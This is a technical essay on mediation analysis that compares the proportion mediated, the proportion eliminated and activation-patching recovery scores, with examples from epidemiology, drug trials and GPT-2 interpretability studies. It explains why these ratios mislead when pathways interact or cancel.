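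The proportion eliminated is the share of the total effect that would disappear, leaving only the controlled direct effect, if someone fixed the mediator at a chosen value for everybody. If nobody smoked, the variant's effect would shrink by about 61%. VanderWeele (2016) says in *Mediation Analysis* that controlled direct effects are often more relevant to policy than natural ones, because they describe what remains after an intervention on the mediator. Naimi (2014) similarly criticizes natural effects for their ambiguous policy implications. The proportion eliminated also requires weaker assumptions, because it uses only the total effect and the controlled direct effect, and neither requires the cross-world assumption.

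The documentation for the statistics package SAS includes an example in which most of the indirect effect involves no interaction. It makes a useful comparison with the other two cases:

| Case | Mediated | Attributable to interaction | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme trial | 30% | 49% | 57% |
| Variant and lung cancer | 6% | 59% | 61% |
| SAS example | 49% | 8% | 54% |

The proportions eliminated differ by at most seven percentage points, while the proportions mediated range from 6% to 49%. Removing a mediator can therefore eliminate more than half of an effect even if very little of the effect passes through it.

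The proportion eliminated also depends on the value at which the mediator is fixed. Giving every patient in Pearl's trial the enzyme would raise the drug's effect from 46 points to 50, so the proportion eliminated would be −9%.

The same distinction applies when researchers set a component's output to zero. Suppose that zeroing the mediator in the invented example changes the clean outcome from 4 to 1 and leaves the corrupted outcome at 0. The controlled direct effect is then 1, as is each of the other three parts. The proportion eliminated is 75%, compared with the shares of 25% and 50% already given for the same mediator.

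### Rules for allocating the interaction

A researcher who wants a single percentage for the mediator has to decide whether to assign all of the mediated interaction to the mediator, all of it to the bypass, or half to each. The alternative is to report the interaction separately. The table applies these rules to the two gates, the invented example, and a system without interaction in which each route contributes half.

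| Rule | AND gate | OR gate | Invented example | No interaction (0, ½, ½, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the mediator | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| None to the mediator | 0% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Separate (mediator / bypass / interaction) | 0 / 0 / 100% | 100 / 100 / −100% | 25 / 50 / 25% | 50 / 50 / 0% |

When the question is how much of an effect is mediated, VanderWeele favors giving all of the mediated interaction to the mediator, because this interaction arises only if the exposure changes the mediator. The argument is convincing for the AND gate, where reflux causes cancer only through inflammation and a share of 0% for inflammation would be absurd. In the OR gate, however, the rule gives the bypass all of the effect and the mediator none, although the two do exactly the same thing. VanderWeele also acknowledges that the mediated interaction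 is both a direct and a mediated effect, and that the indirect effect of interest may depend on the context.

Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the two-way splits. Lee prefers the pure indirect effect because it contains no interaction, and leaves the interaction in the direct effect. This works for the OR gate, where the mediator can produce the outcome unaided, but it gives the mediator no credit in the AND gate. Lee also points out that if we exchange the treatment and control labels, the preferred split becomes the other one.

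In medicine, it is usually clear which group was treated. In a patching experiment with the names swapped, the correct answer is "Mary" for one prompt and "John" for the other, and either prompt could be the clean input. Exchanging them turns denoising into noising, so the mediator's 25% becomes 50%. It also turns an AND gate into an OR gate, because if a behavior needs two routes, losing either one is enough to stop it.

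The even split avoids this problem because exchanging the clean and corrupted inputs does not change its result. It follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a team's earnings by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. With two routes, the mediator becomes clean either first, adding its pure indirect effect, or second, adding its total indirect effect. In the invented example, these average (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, or 37.5%. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the same kind of averaging to divide the influence of a prediction model's input features into direct and indirect parts. But an even split gives the mediator 50% in the AND gate, in the OR gate and in the system without interaction, so a researcher who saw only that figure could not tell whether disabling the mediator would stop the behavior, halve it or leave it unchanged.

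Reporting the interaction separately distinguishes all three systems. Lee also recommends a separate interaction term, but one that combines the mediated and reference interactions. Lee objects that VanderWeele's three-way version leaves out people who would have the mediator anyway. This disagreement does not affect patching if the corrupted activity is the reference value, because the reference interaction is then zero and the two versions are identical.

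The separate figures still depend on the outcome scale, since a nonlinear change of scale can create or remove an interaction. They also do not give a single fraction of the behavior that flows through the mediator. In the OR gate, the mediator and the bypass each account for 100% of the effect and the interaction for −100%, which correctly describes two redundant routes.

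## The proportion mediated and how it fails

When there is interaction, more than one indirect effect could be used in the proportion mediated. Dividing by the total effect causes other problems, even without interaction. Medical statisticians encountered these problems in the 1990s, when some proposed a similar ratio for deciding which measurements could stand in for a patient's health or survival.

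### From path analysis to drug trials

The proportion mediated grew out of path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed around 1920 to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coats of guinea pigs. Path analysis, like the regression approach to mediation, multiplies the coefficients along a route. In 1975 the sociologists Duane Alwin and Robert Hauser described how to decompose effects in path models. If a model is linear and has no interactions, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, so it is natural to express each as a percentage of the total.

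Psychologists took up mediation in the 1980s, largely through a 1986 paper by Reuben Baron and David Kenny. A search of the later literature in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2017) found that most mediation studies report no effect size. The rest report either the proportion mediated or the indirect effect divided by the direct effect.

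Epidemiologists calculated a similar figure from relative risks. *Mediation analysis in epidemiology* (Richiardi, Bellocco and Zugna, 2013) gives an invented example in which people of low socioeconomic status have 2.3 times the lung cancer risk of people of high status. Adjusting for smoking lowers the relative risk to 1.2. The "percent excess risk explained" by smoking is (2.3 − 1.2) / (2.3 − 1) = 85%.

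In drug trials, the same kind of calculation served to judge surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces the outcome of real interest because it is available sooner, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion: after adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment should have no remaining effect on the outcome. No trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin proposed a graded version in 1992, the proportion of treatment effect explained:

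proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the surrogate) / (unadjusted effect).

A value near 1 would suggest that almost all of the benefit runs through the surrogate, so later trials could measure the surrogate alone.

In 1997, Danyu Lin, Thomas Fleming and Victor De Gruttola pointed out that estimates of the ratio are too imprecise to be useful unless the treatment effect is very strong. Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs objected in 1998 that the ratio can be below 0 or above 1, so it is not a proportion. Statisticians increasingly turned to comparing many trials to test whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

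Confounding between the surrogate and the outcome can also distort the adjustment, even in a randomized trial. Richiardi and colleagues illustrate this with the lung cancer example. Suppose a family history of lung cancer multiplies the risk by 2.5, and 20% of nonsmokers of low status have one, compared with 5% of nonsmokers of high status. That difference alone could produce the remaining relative risk of 1.2, in which case smoking would explain about 100% of the excess risk instead of 85%.

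A ratio that is correct for one drug may not hold for another, because the second drug may affect the outcome differently through routes that bypass the mediator. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack patients because these drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

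### What a true share requires

The proportion mediated is a share of the total effect in the ordinary sense only if the indirect and direct effects have the same sign. Otherwise, they offset each other. The total effect must also be clearly different from zero, given the uncertainty in its estimate. The researcher also has to state how the calculation treats interaction, because that choice changed the mediator's share from 25% to 50% in the earlier example.

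### Pathways that cancel

Suppose a mediator adds 3 to the outcome, its bypass subtracts 2.5, and the two do not interact. The total effect is 0.5, so the proportion mediated is 3 / 0.5 = 600%, and the bypass's share is −500%. In a patching experiment, denoising and noising would both give 600%, so agreement between the two methods does not rule out this kind of cancellation.

The ratio also changes wildly with small changes in the bypass. In the table below, the mediator always adds 3:

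| Effect of the bypass | Total effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 100% |
| −2.5 | 0.5 | 600% |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | 3,000% |
| −3 | 0 | undefined |
| −3.1 | −0.1 | −3,000% |
| −6 | −3 | −100% |

The philosopher Germund Hesslow gave the classic example of such cancellation in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The pill's direct effect is harmful, and its indirect effect through pregnancy is protective. For women who would not have become pregnant without the pill, the indirect effect is zero and the pill only does harm. Among women likely to conceive without it, the total effect could be close to zero or even protective. The proportion mediated would then be huge, undefined or negative, even though the pill acts on the body the same way in both groups.

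Richiardi and colleagues describe a similar case. People who walk to work get more exercise, which protects them against heart disease, but they also breathe more polluted air, which promotes it. If air pollution is the mediator, the harmful indirect effect could exactly offset the protective direct one. The total effect of walking would then be zero, and the proportion mediated would be undefined.

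Cancellation between a mediator and its bypass is easy to notice, because the ratio always falls below 0% or above 100%. Cancellation between two mediators can leave an unremarkable percentage. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness*, surveyed 568 design students at Chinese universities. They asked how strongly the students felt that AI might replace design work, and how capable of innovation the students considered themselves. The two measures rose together, with a total effect of 0.347, and the researchers divided this among two motivations and a direct route:

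| Route | Effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion focus (seeking growth and achievement) | 0.093 | 26.8% |
| Prevention focus (avoiding losses and mistakes) | −0.088 | −25.5% |
| Both motivations together | 0.0045 | 1.3% |
| Direct | 0.342 | 98.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined indirect effect runs from −0.043 to 0.060 and so includes zero. A reader who saw only the 1.3% would conclude that these motivations hardly matter. A researcher who had measured only promotion focus would have drawn a different conclusion, since the study's regression with that mediator alone implies a share of about 21%. Neither figure looks suspicious. (The data come from a single questionnaire, so the study establishes associations and not causes.)

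A single mediator can also have effects of opposite sign in different people. In the same survey, the indirect effect through prevention focus was positive (0.066) for students who scored low on critical thinking about AI and negative (−0.129) for those who scored high. Averaging over both groups partly cancels these effects before the ratio is calculated. The condition that effects have the same sign should therefore hold within groups as well as on average, which is difficult to check in people.

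### Mediation without a detectable total effect

Opposing pathways led to a long dispute about whether a study that finds no total effect may still look for mediation. Baron and Kenny's procedure tests the total effect first and stops if the result is not statistically significant, on the ground that there is then nothing to mediate. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Total-effect test may erroneously reject so-called "full" or "complete" mediation*, sort later opinions into three groups. Some researchers kept the test, some skipped it when they suspected pathways of opposite sign, and some wanted to drop it entirely.

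Han and colleagues prove that the test can wrongly reject mediation even when the entire effect runs through the mediator and nothing opposes it, because the total effect is the product of two steps and can be much smaller than either. Suppose each unit of exposure changes the mediator by 0.39 and each unit of the mediator changes the outcome by 0.39, both medium-sized effects by psychology's usual conventions. With 100 participants and standardized variables, each step is about 3.9 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical sampling error in an estimate). The total effect is 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.15, only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. A researcher would easily detect both steps but would probably miss the total effect.

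There is therefore a strong case for dropping the test when the question is whether mediation exists. That case does not extend to estimating the proportion mediated, because the total effect is its denominator. In this example the true proportion is 100%, but the study could not estimate it with any precision.

### Dividing by a small number

When a total effect is small compared with its standard error, the estimated total in some samples will happen to be very close to zero, and the ratio in those samples will be enormous. To see how often, let I be the indirect effect, treated as known for simplicity, and let T be the estimated total effect. The ratio I/T is larger than some number r, in either direction, whenever T lies between −|I|/r and |I|/r. For large r this is a narrow band around zero, and the chance that T falls inside it is roughly the width of the band times the height of T's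 probability density at zero, f(0):

P(|I/T| > r) ≈ 2|I| f(0) / r.

Doubling r only halves this probability, so the ratio has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. The tails are so heavy that the ratio has no theoretical mean or variance. In a simulation, a few samples with a total effect near zero can dominate the average.

How much this matters in practice depends on f(0). If T is normally distributed, f(0) is about 1,800 times smaller when the true value of T is four standard errors from zero than when it is one standard error away. At four standard errors, extreme ratios almost never occur.

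The delta method is one of three main ways to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio. It approximates the ratio with a linear function near the estimated values and calculates a standard error from this approximation. The resulting interval is symmetric, although the true distribution is often skewed.

Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids the division. If the true proportion is r, then the indirect effect minus r times the total effect must be zero. The method tests this for every possible r and keeps all the values that the data do not reject. The difference between the two methods is clearest in an example. Suppose that the indirect effect has a standard error of 0.3 and the direct effect one of 0.4, with independent errors, so that the standard error of the total is 0.5:

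| | Strong effects | Weak effects |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 1 | 0.4 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total effect | 2 | 0.8 |
| Proportion mediated | 50% | 50% |
| 95% interval, delta method | 25.5% to 74.5% | −11.3% to 111.3% |
| 95% interval, Fieller's method | 26.0% to 82.9% | every possible value |

With strong effects, the delta-method and Fieller intervals are similar, although Fieller's extends further upward. With weak effects, the total effect is 1.6 standard errors from zero, and Fieller's method does not exclude any value. Fieller's confidence set is always unbounded when the total effect is not significant at the same level. This is correct, because a total effect that could be zero is compatible with arbitrarily large ratios. The delta method still gives a finite interval, which makes the estimate look more informative than it is.

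The third method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the study's participants, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio in each. The middle 95% of these ratios form the interval. This interval can be asymmetric, so it can follow a skewed distribution, but like the delta method's interval, it has finite limits even when the total effect could be zero.

Cheng, Spiegelman and Li (2021), in *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion*, compared bootstrap and delta-method confidence intervals on simulated data without interaction or confounding. For a continuous outcome, the bootstrap needed 500 participants for its intervals to contain the true proportion about as often as they should, and the delta method needed 1,000. For a disease that affected 3% of unexposed people, the bootstrap needed 5,000. The delta method also needed 5,000 if the exposure raised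 the odds of disease by at least half, but 20,000 if it raised them by a fifth. In some of the smaller samples, fewer than 80% of the delta method's 95% intervals contained the true value.

### How many participants are enough

The usual rule that estimating the proportion mediated requires at least 500 participants comes from *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures* (Mackinnon, Warsi and Dwyer, 1995), which simulated studies with 10 to 5,000 participants and 64 combinations of effects. Different formulas for the standard error of the indirect effect agreed closely at 50 participants in most cases, but accurate estimates of the proportion mediated required 500. The ratio of the indirect to the direct effect was unstable below 2,000 participants.

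Miočević and colleagues later showed that 500 participants are not always enough. They simulated 1,000 studies for each of 320 combinations of effects and sample sizes. The proportion mediated had little bias with at least 500 participants and a medium or large direct effect. When the direct effect was small or zero, it could still be badly biased with 1,000 participants. Its confidence intervals also did not reliably narrow as the samples grew. Dividing the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome gave a measure that avoided these problems and became steadily more accurate with more data.

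The heavy tails explain this pattern. The ratio's stability depends on how many standard errors separate the total effect from zero, and in the simulations a small direct effect often meant a small total effect. If a mediator carries the whole effect through two steps of 0.14 each, the total effect is about 0.02, which is only 0.6 standard errors from zero with 1,000 participants. Reaching four standard errors would take about 42,000 participants. A fixed minimum sample size is therefore a poor substitute for checking the total effect. The same instability arises when researchers average patching scores over prompts and some of those prompts have a small total effect.

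For the rare disease, Cheng and colleagues also found that estimates of the proportion were worse when the total effect was small. With 1,000 participants or fewer, these estimates were usually off by more than 30% of the true value, though estimates of the indirect effect had little bias at 1,000.

### A large share of a trivial effect

The proportion mediated can be large even when the total effect is too small to matter. Suppose one drug lowers blood pressure by 0.5 mmHg, 0.45 of it through a hormone, and a second drug lowers it by 20 mmHg, 6 of it through the same hormone. The hormone mediates 90% of the first drug's effect and only 30% of the second's, but the reduction through the hormone is about 13 times as large with the second drug. A large enough trial would estimate the 90% very accurately, but the first drug's benefit would still be too small for patients to notice.

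### The ratio in published research

Researchers still report the proportion mediated despite decades of warnings. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, reviewed 174 epidemiological studies published between 2015 and 2019. The proportion mediated was by far the most common measure of relative size, reported in 65 studies, 21 of which had fewer than 500 participants. It was especially common in studies that used the newer methods based on natural effects. Although these methods define direct and indirect effects better, 19 of the 23 studies that used them still reported the ratio.

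Only 17 of the 174 studies tested for an interaction between exposure and mediator. Eight of those found a significant one, and two took it into account when estimating the effects. So for most published proportions, a reader cannot tell whether the pure and total indirect effects would have given different answers.

Rijnhart and colleagues advise researchers to calculate the ratio only if the sample is large enough, the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, and the effects are big enough to matter. Otherwise they recommend reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval.

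### Remedies and their costs

Some researchers calculate the ratio only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Lepik, Auwerx and colleagues (2026) do this in *LiMA*, a study of how proteins and other molecules mediate the effects of risk factors such as obesity on disease. The rule prevents absurd percentages, but it excludes cases in which a pathway opposes the rest of the system, which may be the most interesting ones. It can also introduce bias, because researchers only know the estimated signs. If a positive effect runs entirely through the mediator, the true direct effect is zero, and its estimate will be negative in about half of all samples. Discarding those samples leaves only ratios below 100%, so full mediation will look partial.

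Reporting the direct and indirect effects separately, each with an interval, avoids the division. A reader can then see that effects of 3 and −2.5 add up to a total effect of 0.5, and can judge whether a blood pressure change of 0.45 mmHg is large enough to matter. But effects in different units are hard to compare. Miočević and colleagues favor dividing the indirect effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which puts effects on a common scale. However, this measure depends on how much the outcome varies in the sample, so the same effect looks smaller in a more diverse population. It also doesn't show how much of the total effect the mediator accounts for.

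A third remedy is to divide the absolute size of each effect by the sum of the absolute sizes. With effects of 3 and −2.5, the mediator's share becomes 3 / 5.5 = 55%. These shares always lie between 0% and 100% and add up to 100%, but they are no longer shares of the total effect, and they don't show whether a pathway helps or hinders. They also depend on how the researcher groups the mediators. In the survey of design students, promotion focus would receive 18% and prevention focus 17%, for a total of 35%, but the two would receive only 1.3% if they were treated as one mediator. Noise also biases the shares, because the absolute value of an estimate is positive even when the true effect is zero.

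Separate reporting loses the least information of these remedies, and anyone who still wants a ratio can calculate it from the published effects. There is still a reasonable case for publishing the ratio when its conditions hold, because it has no units, is easy to understand, and helps researchers decide which of several pathways to pursue first. Lepik and colleagues want accurate proportions because a biased figure can lead funders to spend money on the wrong drug target.

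Cheng and colleagues provide an example that meets the conditions fairly well. They analyzed data on 1,731 HIV patients in Eswatini from a trial that compared early treatment with standard care. Early treatment reduced the odds of dropping out of care or dying within a year to 0.23 times the odds under standard care. The researchers estimated how much of this reduction was due to more regular clinic visits in the first six months. The indirect effect corresponded to an odds ratio of 0.55. On the logarithmic scale, where the direct and indirect effects add up, the proportion mediated was −0.60 / −1.47 = 41%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 54%. The direct and indirect effects had the same sign, the total effect was large, and the delta method and the bootstrap gave similar intervals. Adjusting for many more patient characteristics left the estimate at around 40%. The analysis assumed that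 treatment and clinic visits do not interact, and under that assumption it is fair to say that about two fifths of the benefit came through regular visits.

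## Recovery scores as shares of an effect

A recovery score is a proportion mediated that researchers calculate from forward passes instead of regressions. The direction of the patch determines which effect goes into the numerator. Several well-known patching studies use a denominator other than the total effect.

### From patched runs to effects

Denoising produces the outcome Y(a', M(a)), so its recovery score is

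[Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] / [Y(a) − Y(a')] = pure indirect effect / total effect.

The numerator is the definition of the pure indirect effect, so this equality holds for any network. Noising produces the outcome Y(a, M(a')), and the same formula gives

[Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] / [Y(a) − Y(a')] = pure direct effect / total effect.

The recovery score of a noised run therefore measures the bypass. The mediator's share is the part that noising removed, which is 1 minus that score:

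[Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] / [Y(a) − Y(a')] = total indirect effect / total effect.

In the same way, 1 minus the denoising score is the total direct effect divided by the total effect.

| Share of the total effect | Effect measured | Invented example | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored by denoising | Pure indirect | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Lost under noising | Total indirect | 50% | 100% | 0% |
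| Surviving noising | Pure direct | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Not restored by denoising | Total direct | 75% | 100% | 0% |

The share of the effect lost under noising minus the share restored by denoising equals the mediated interaction divided by the total effect. A researcher who applies the recovery formula to both patched runs can easily miss this interaction, because the formula gives the share restored by denoising and the share that survives noising. Both shares are 0% for the AND gate and 100% for the OR gate, even though the mediated interaction is as large as the total effect in each case.

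### What the percentage divides by

The recovery score subtracts the corrupted outcome in both the numerator and the denominator. Another common percentage divides by the clean outcome alone. The two agree when the corrupted outcome is zero, as in the invented example. They diverge if a fixed bias in the model adds 4 to every run, or if the corrupted prompt favors the wrong answer as strongly as the clean prompt favors the right one. The mediator's effects are the same in every row of this table:

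| Corrupted, denoised, noised, clean | Recovery score (denoising) | Denoised outcome / clean outcome | Loss under noising / total effect | Loss under noising / clean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4, 5, 6, 8 | 25% | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |
| −2, −1, 0, 2 | 25% | −50% | 50% | 100% |

In the second row, even a patch that changes nothing leaves the outcome at 4, which is 50% of the clean value of 8. In the third row, noising moves the logit difference only halfway to the corrupted outcome, but it seems to abolish the whole behavior because the difference falls to zero.

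Later papers disagree about where the recovery score came from. Zhang and Nanda credit the normalization to Wang and colleagues. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, call it a standard metric introduced by Meng and colleagues. Neither of the credited groups uses this score for its main results.

Meng and colleagues report raw differences in probability, so the 8.7% they give for the layer-15 state means 8.7 percentage points, not a share of the total effect. Dividing it by the total effect of 18.6 points gives a share of about 47%. The same division gives 35% for the strongest MLP contribution at the subject's last token (6.6 points) and 9% for attention there (1.6 points).

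Vig and colleagues divide by the starting outcome, Y(a'), because the raw values vary so much between sentences. In their "nurse" example, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. If patching some neurons doubled the starting ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1, which is a 100% increase in the ratio but only about 1% of the total effect. For a single sentence, dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the recovery score, since Y(a') cancels.

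Wang and colleagues divide by the clean outcome and report that their circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56). The outcome on ABC prompts averages about zero, so subtracting it would hardly change this percentage.

The choice matters much more in another of their experiments, on four "S-inhibition" heads that steer the attention of later heads away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' output with activity from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, a loss of 6.71, or 189% of the clean outcome. But swapping the roles roughly reverses the outcome, so the corrupted outcome should average about −3.55. The total effect is then about 7.1, and the total indirect effect of the four heads is about 95% of it.

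Dividing by the clean outcome shows how much of the model's preference for the right name is left, because a logit difference of zero means no preference. It gives a mediated share only if the corrupted outcome is close to zero. If a paper reports both outcomes, readers can calculate either percentage.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend treating denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity. This fits the gates, since each input of an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, and each input of an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. The terms are harder to apply to partial effects, and they introduce them under the simplification that a patch either affects performance or doesn't. The mediator in the invented example, with shares of 25% and 50%, is neither sufficient for the behavior nor fully necessary.

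Whether a component is sufficient depends on the corrupted run, which supplies everything the patch does not. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, denoising the head gives a recovery score of 0%, because the neuron receives "Nobel" without "Peace". If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", the score is 100%, although the model and the head's clean output are the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when searching for components, partly because denoising then detects more of them.

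Even when both words are random, denoising the neuron restores the whole behavior. The neuron still needs the head to produce the answer. Its saved activity comes from the clean run, where the head had already supplied "Nobel", so the patch includes the head's contribution. "Sufficient" therefore describes the saved activity, not the component's own computation. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit. The rest of the circuit can lie upstream, as the head does here, and noising the head would destroy the behavior.

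A patch can also get a good score by damaging the model. When the two prompts have opposite answers, the corrupted run favors the wrong name, so anything that weakens that preference improves the logit difference, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. Suppose the clean and corrupted logit differences are 3.5 and −3.5. A patch that leaves the model with no preference scores (0 + 3.5) / 7 = 50%, even though the model now chooses between the names no better than chance. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the logits of the individual answers to catch such cases.

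Necessity depends on the clean run in the same way. Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the circuit's main "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The name movers are hardly necessary while these backups are available, but the small drop does not measure how much the name movers contribute when they are working.

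Noising can also replace the original information with misleading information. In a variation of the S-inhibition experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the heads' information about the repeated name's position and changed only the information about which name it was. Substituting an unrelated name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, and substituting the other name in the sentence lowered it to 1.77. The second drop includes the effect of steering the later heads toward the wrong name, so it overstates how much the model depends on having the information.

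### What 100%, 0% and a sum of 100% mean

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), an analysis of the Go program Leela Zero, a score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means it is responsible for the whole effect. These are fair descriptions of a single patch, but the scores alone don't show that a component with 100% is the only relevant one or that a component with 0% is irrelevant.

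The OR gate is a counterexample to the first conclusion, because denoising either input restores 100%. The neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit is another, because the behavior also needs the head. The conclusion can fail even if the components are independent and none lies upstream of another. Suppose three components add 4, 2 and −2 to the outcome. The total effect is 4, so denoising the first component restores 100%, and noising it removes 100%. But the total effect would be 2 without the second component and 6 without the third. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in real models, where some heads consistently work against the right answer. A researcher who leaves those heads out can seem to have recovered all of the performance after finding only half of the helpful heads.

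A score of 0% is just as ambiguous, since the inputs of each gate get 0% in one of the two experiments. Even a component that scores 0% in both experiments can matter, as a majority gate with three inputs shows. Its outcome is 1 if at least two inputs are clean, and 0 otherwise. Denoising one input leaves the other two corrupted, so the outcome stays at 0, and noising one input leaves the other two clean, so the outcome stays at 1. Each input therefore has no pure indirect effect, no total indirect effect and no mediated interaction, yet the three together produce the entire behavior. A researcher would have to patch at least two of them at once to discover this.

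The majority gate also disproves the claim that the shares of non-overlapping components add up to 100%, since its three shares add up to 0%. For the AND gate, the two inputs' shares add up to 0% under denoising and 200% under noising, and for the OR gate the totals are reversed. When components follow one another, their shares can add up to more than 100% even without a gate. Patching the entire residual stream at one depth, at every position, always restores 100% of the effect, because nothing bypasses the stream. The shares of the stream after each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers therefore add up to 1,200%.

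In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that patching all the neurons together produced the total effect, which was 112.3 times the starting outcome on average. The effects of patching each neuron separately added up to only 4.0, less than 4% of the total. Part of the gap may arise because the outcome is a ratio of two probabilities, and contributions that add up in the logits multiply in such a ratio. For attention heads, which they tested on different sentences, the separate effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect.

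Shares must add up to 100% if the components' contributions to the outcome are additive, the components together cover every route from input to output, and no route passes through more than one of them. Even then, a share may not be a portion of the whole, because contributions can be negative. For example, three independent components that add 4, 2 and −2 to the outcome have shares of 100%, 50% and −50%.

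## Interaction measured in language models

The gates show that mediated interaction can be as large as the whole effect, but they don't show how large it is in a trained language model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it in June 2026 by denoising and noising attention heads one at a time. Their main experiment covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 1,000 sentence pairs from the indirect object task. Each pair has a clean sentence and an ABC sentence built on the same template.

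### Two rankings of the same heads

Researchers often patch components in order to rank them, and then study the ones at the top. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore ranked the heads by their pure and by their total indirect effects, averaged over the sentence pairs, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They did the same for three other tasks. One of these is the greater-than task, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The results for GPT-2 small were:

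| Task | Corrupted input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | ABC sentence | 0.509 |

The last two correlations are even lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. The comparison also includes models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

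Two rankings can have a low correlation even if the important heads keep their places, because the correlation weights all 144 heads equally and most of them hardly affect the task. The results for individual heads are more informative.

### Interaction as curvature

The explanation starts from the residual stream at the point where the mediator adds its output. Let z' be the stream in the corrupted run, u the change in the mediator's output from corrupted to clean, and v the corresponding change in the bypass. Everything downstream is a function Ψ that turns the stream into the outcome. The four runs are then:

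- Corrupted: Ψ(z')
- Denoising: Ψ(z' + u)
- Noising: Ψ(z' + v)
- Clean: Ψ(z' + u + v)

The mediated interaction is Ψ(z' + u + v) − Ψ(z' + u) − Ψ(z' + v) + Ψ(z').

If the stream is a single number and Ψ(z) = z², multiplying out the squares gives an interaction of 2uv. The factor of 2 is the second derivative of z², which measures how sharply the function curves. If Ψ were a straight line, its second derivative and the interaction would both be zero.

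The general case works the same way. Imagine adding a fraction s of the mediator's change and a fraction t of the bypass's change, which gives the outcome Ψ(z' + su + tv). Raising s from 0 to 1 while t stays at 0 produces the pure indirect effect. Raising s from 0 to 1 while t stays at 1 produces the total indirect effect. The two differ only if the slope in s changes as t increases, and the second derivative with respect to s and t measures that change. Adding it up over all values of s and t between 0 and 1 gives

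mediated interaction = uᵀ H̄ v.

Here H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of Ψ, and H̄ is its average over the parallelogram that has the four runs as its corners. It follows that

|mediated interaction| ≤ ‖u‖ × ‖v‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram),

where ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two changes. The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, which is true of the models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested.

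The interaction is zero if changing the input leaves either the mediator or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant), or if the effects of the mediator and the bypass on the outcome add up.

Making the prompts more similar shrinks the interaction faster than the effects, because the interaction contains both u and v. In the invented example, the mediator's pure effect is 1, the bypass's is 2 and the interaction is 1. Suppose a closer pair of prompts halves both changes, and the only curvature is between the mediator and the bypass. The pure effects become 0.5 and 1, but the interaction becomes 0.25. Denoising then gives 29% instead of 25%, and noising gives 43% instead of 50%.

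Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the patched activity of six heads step by step from its clean value to its corrupted value, which changes u but not v. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same.

Their result explains why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences that differed only in a pronoun, "she" or "he", so both changes were small. The correlation of 0.603 for gender bias is compatible with this, since even small interactions can reorder heads whose effects are small.

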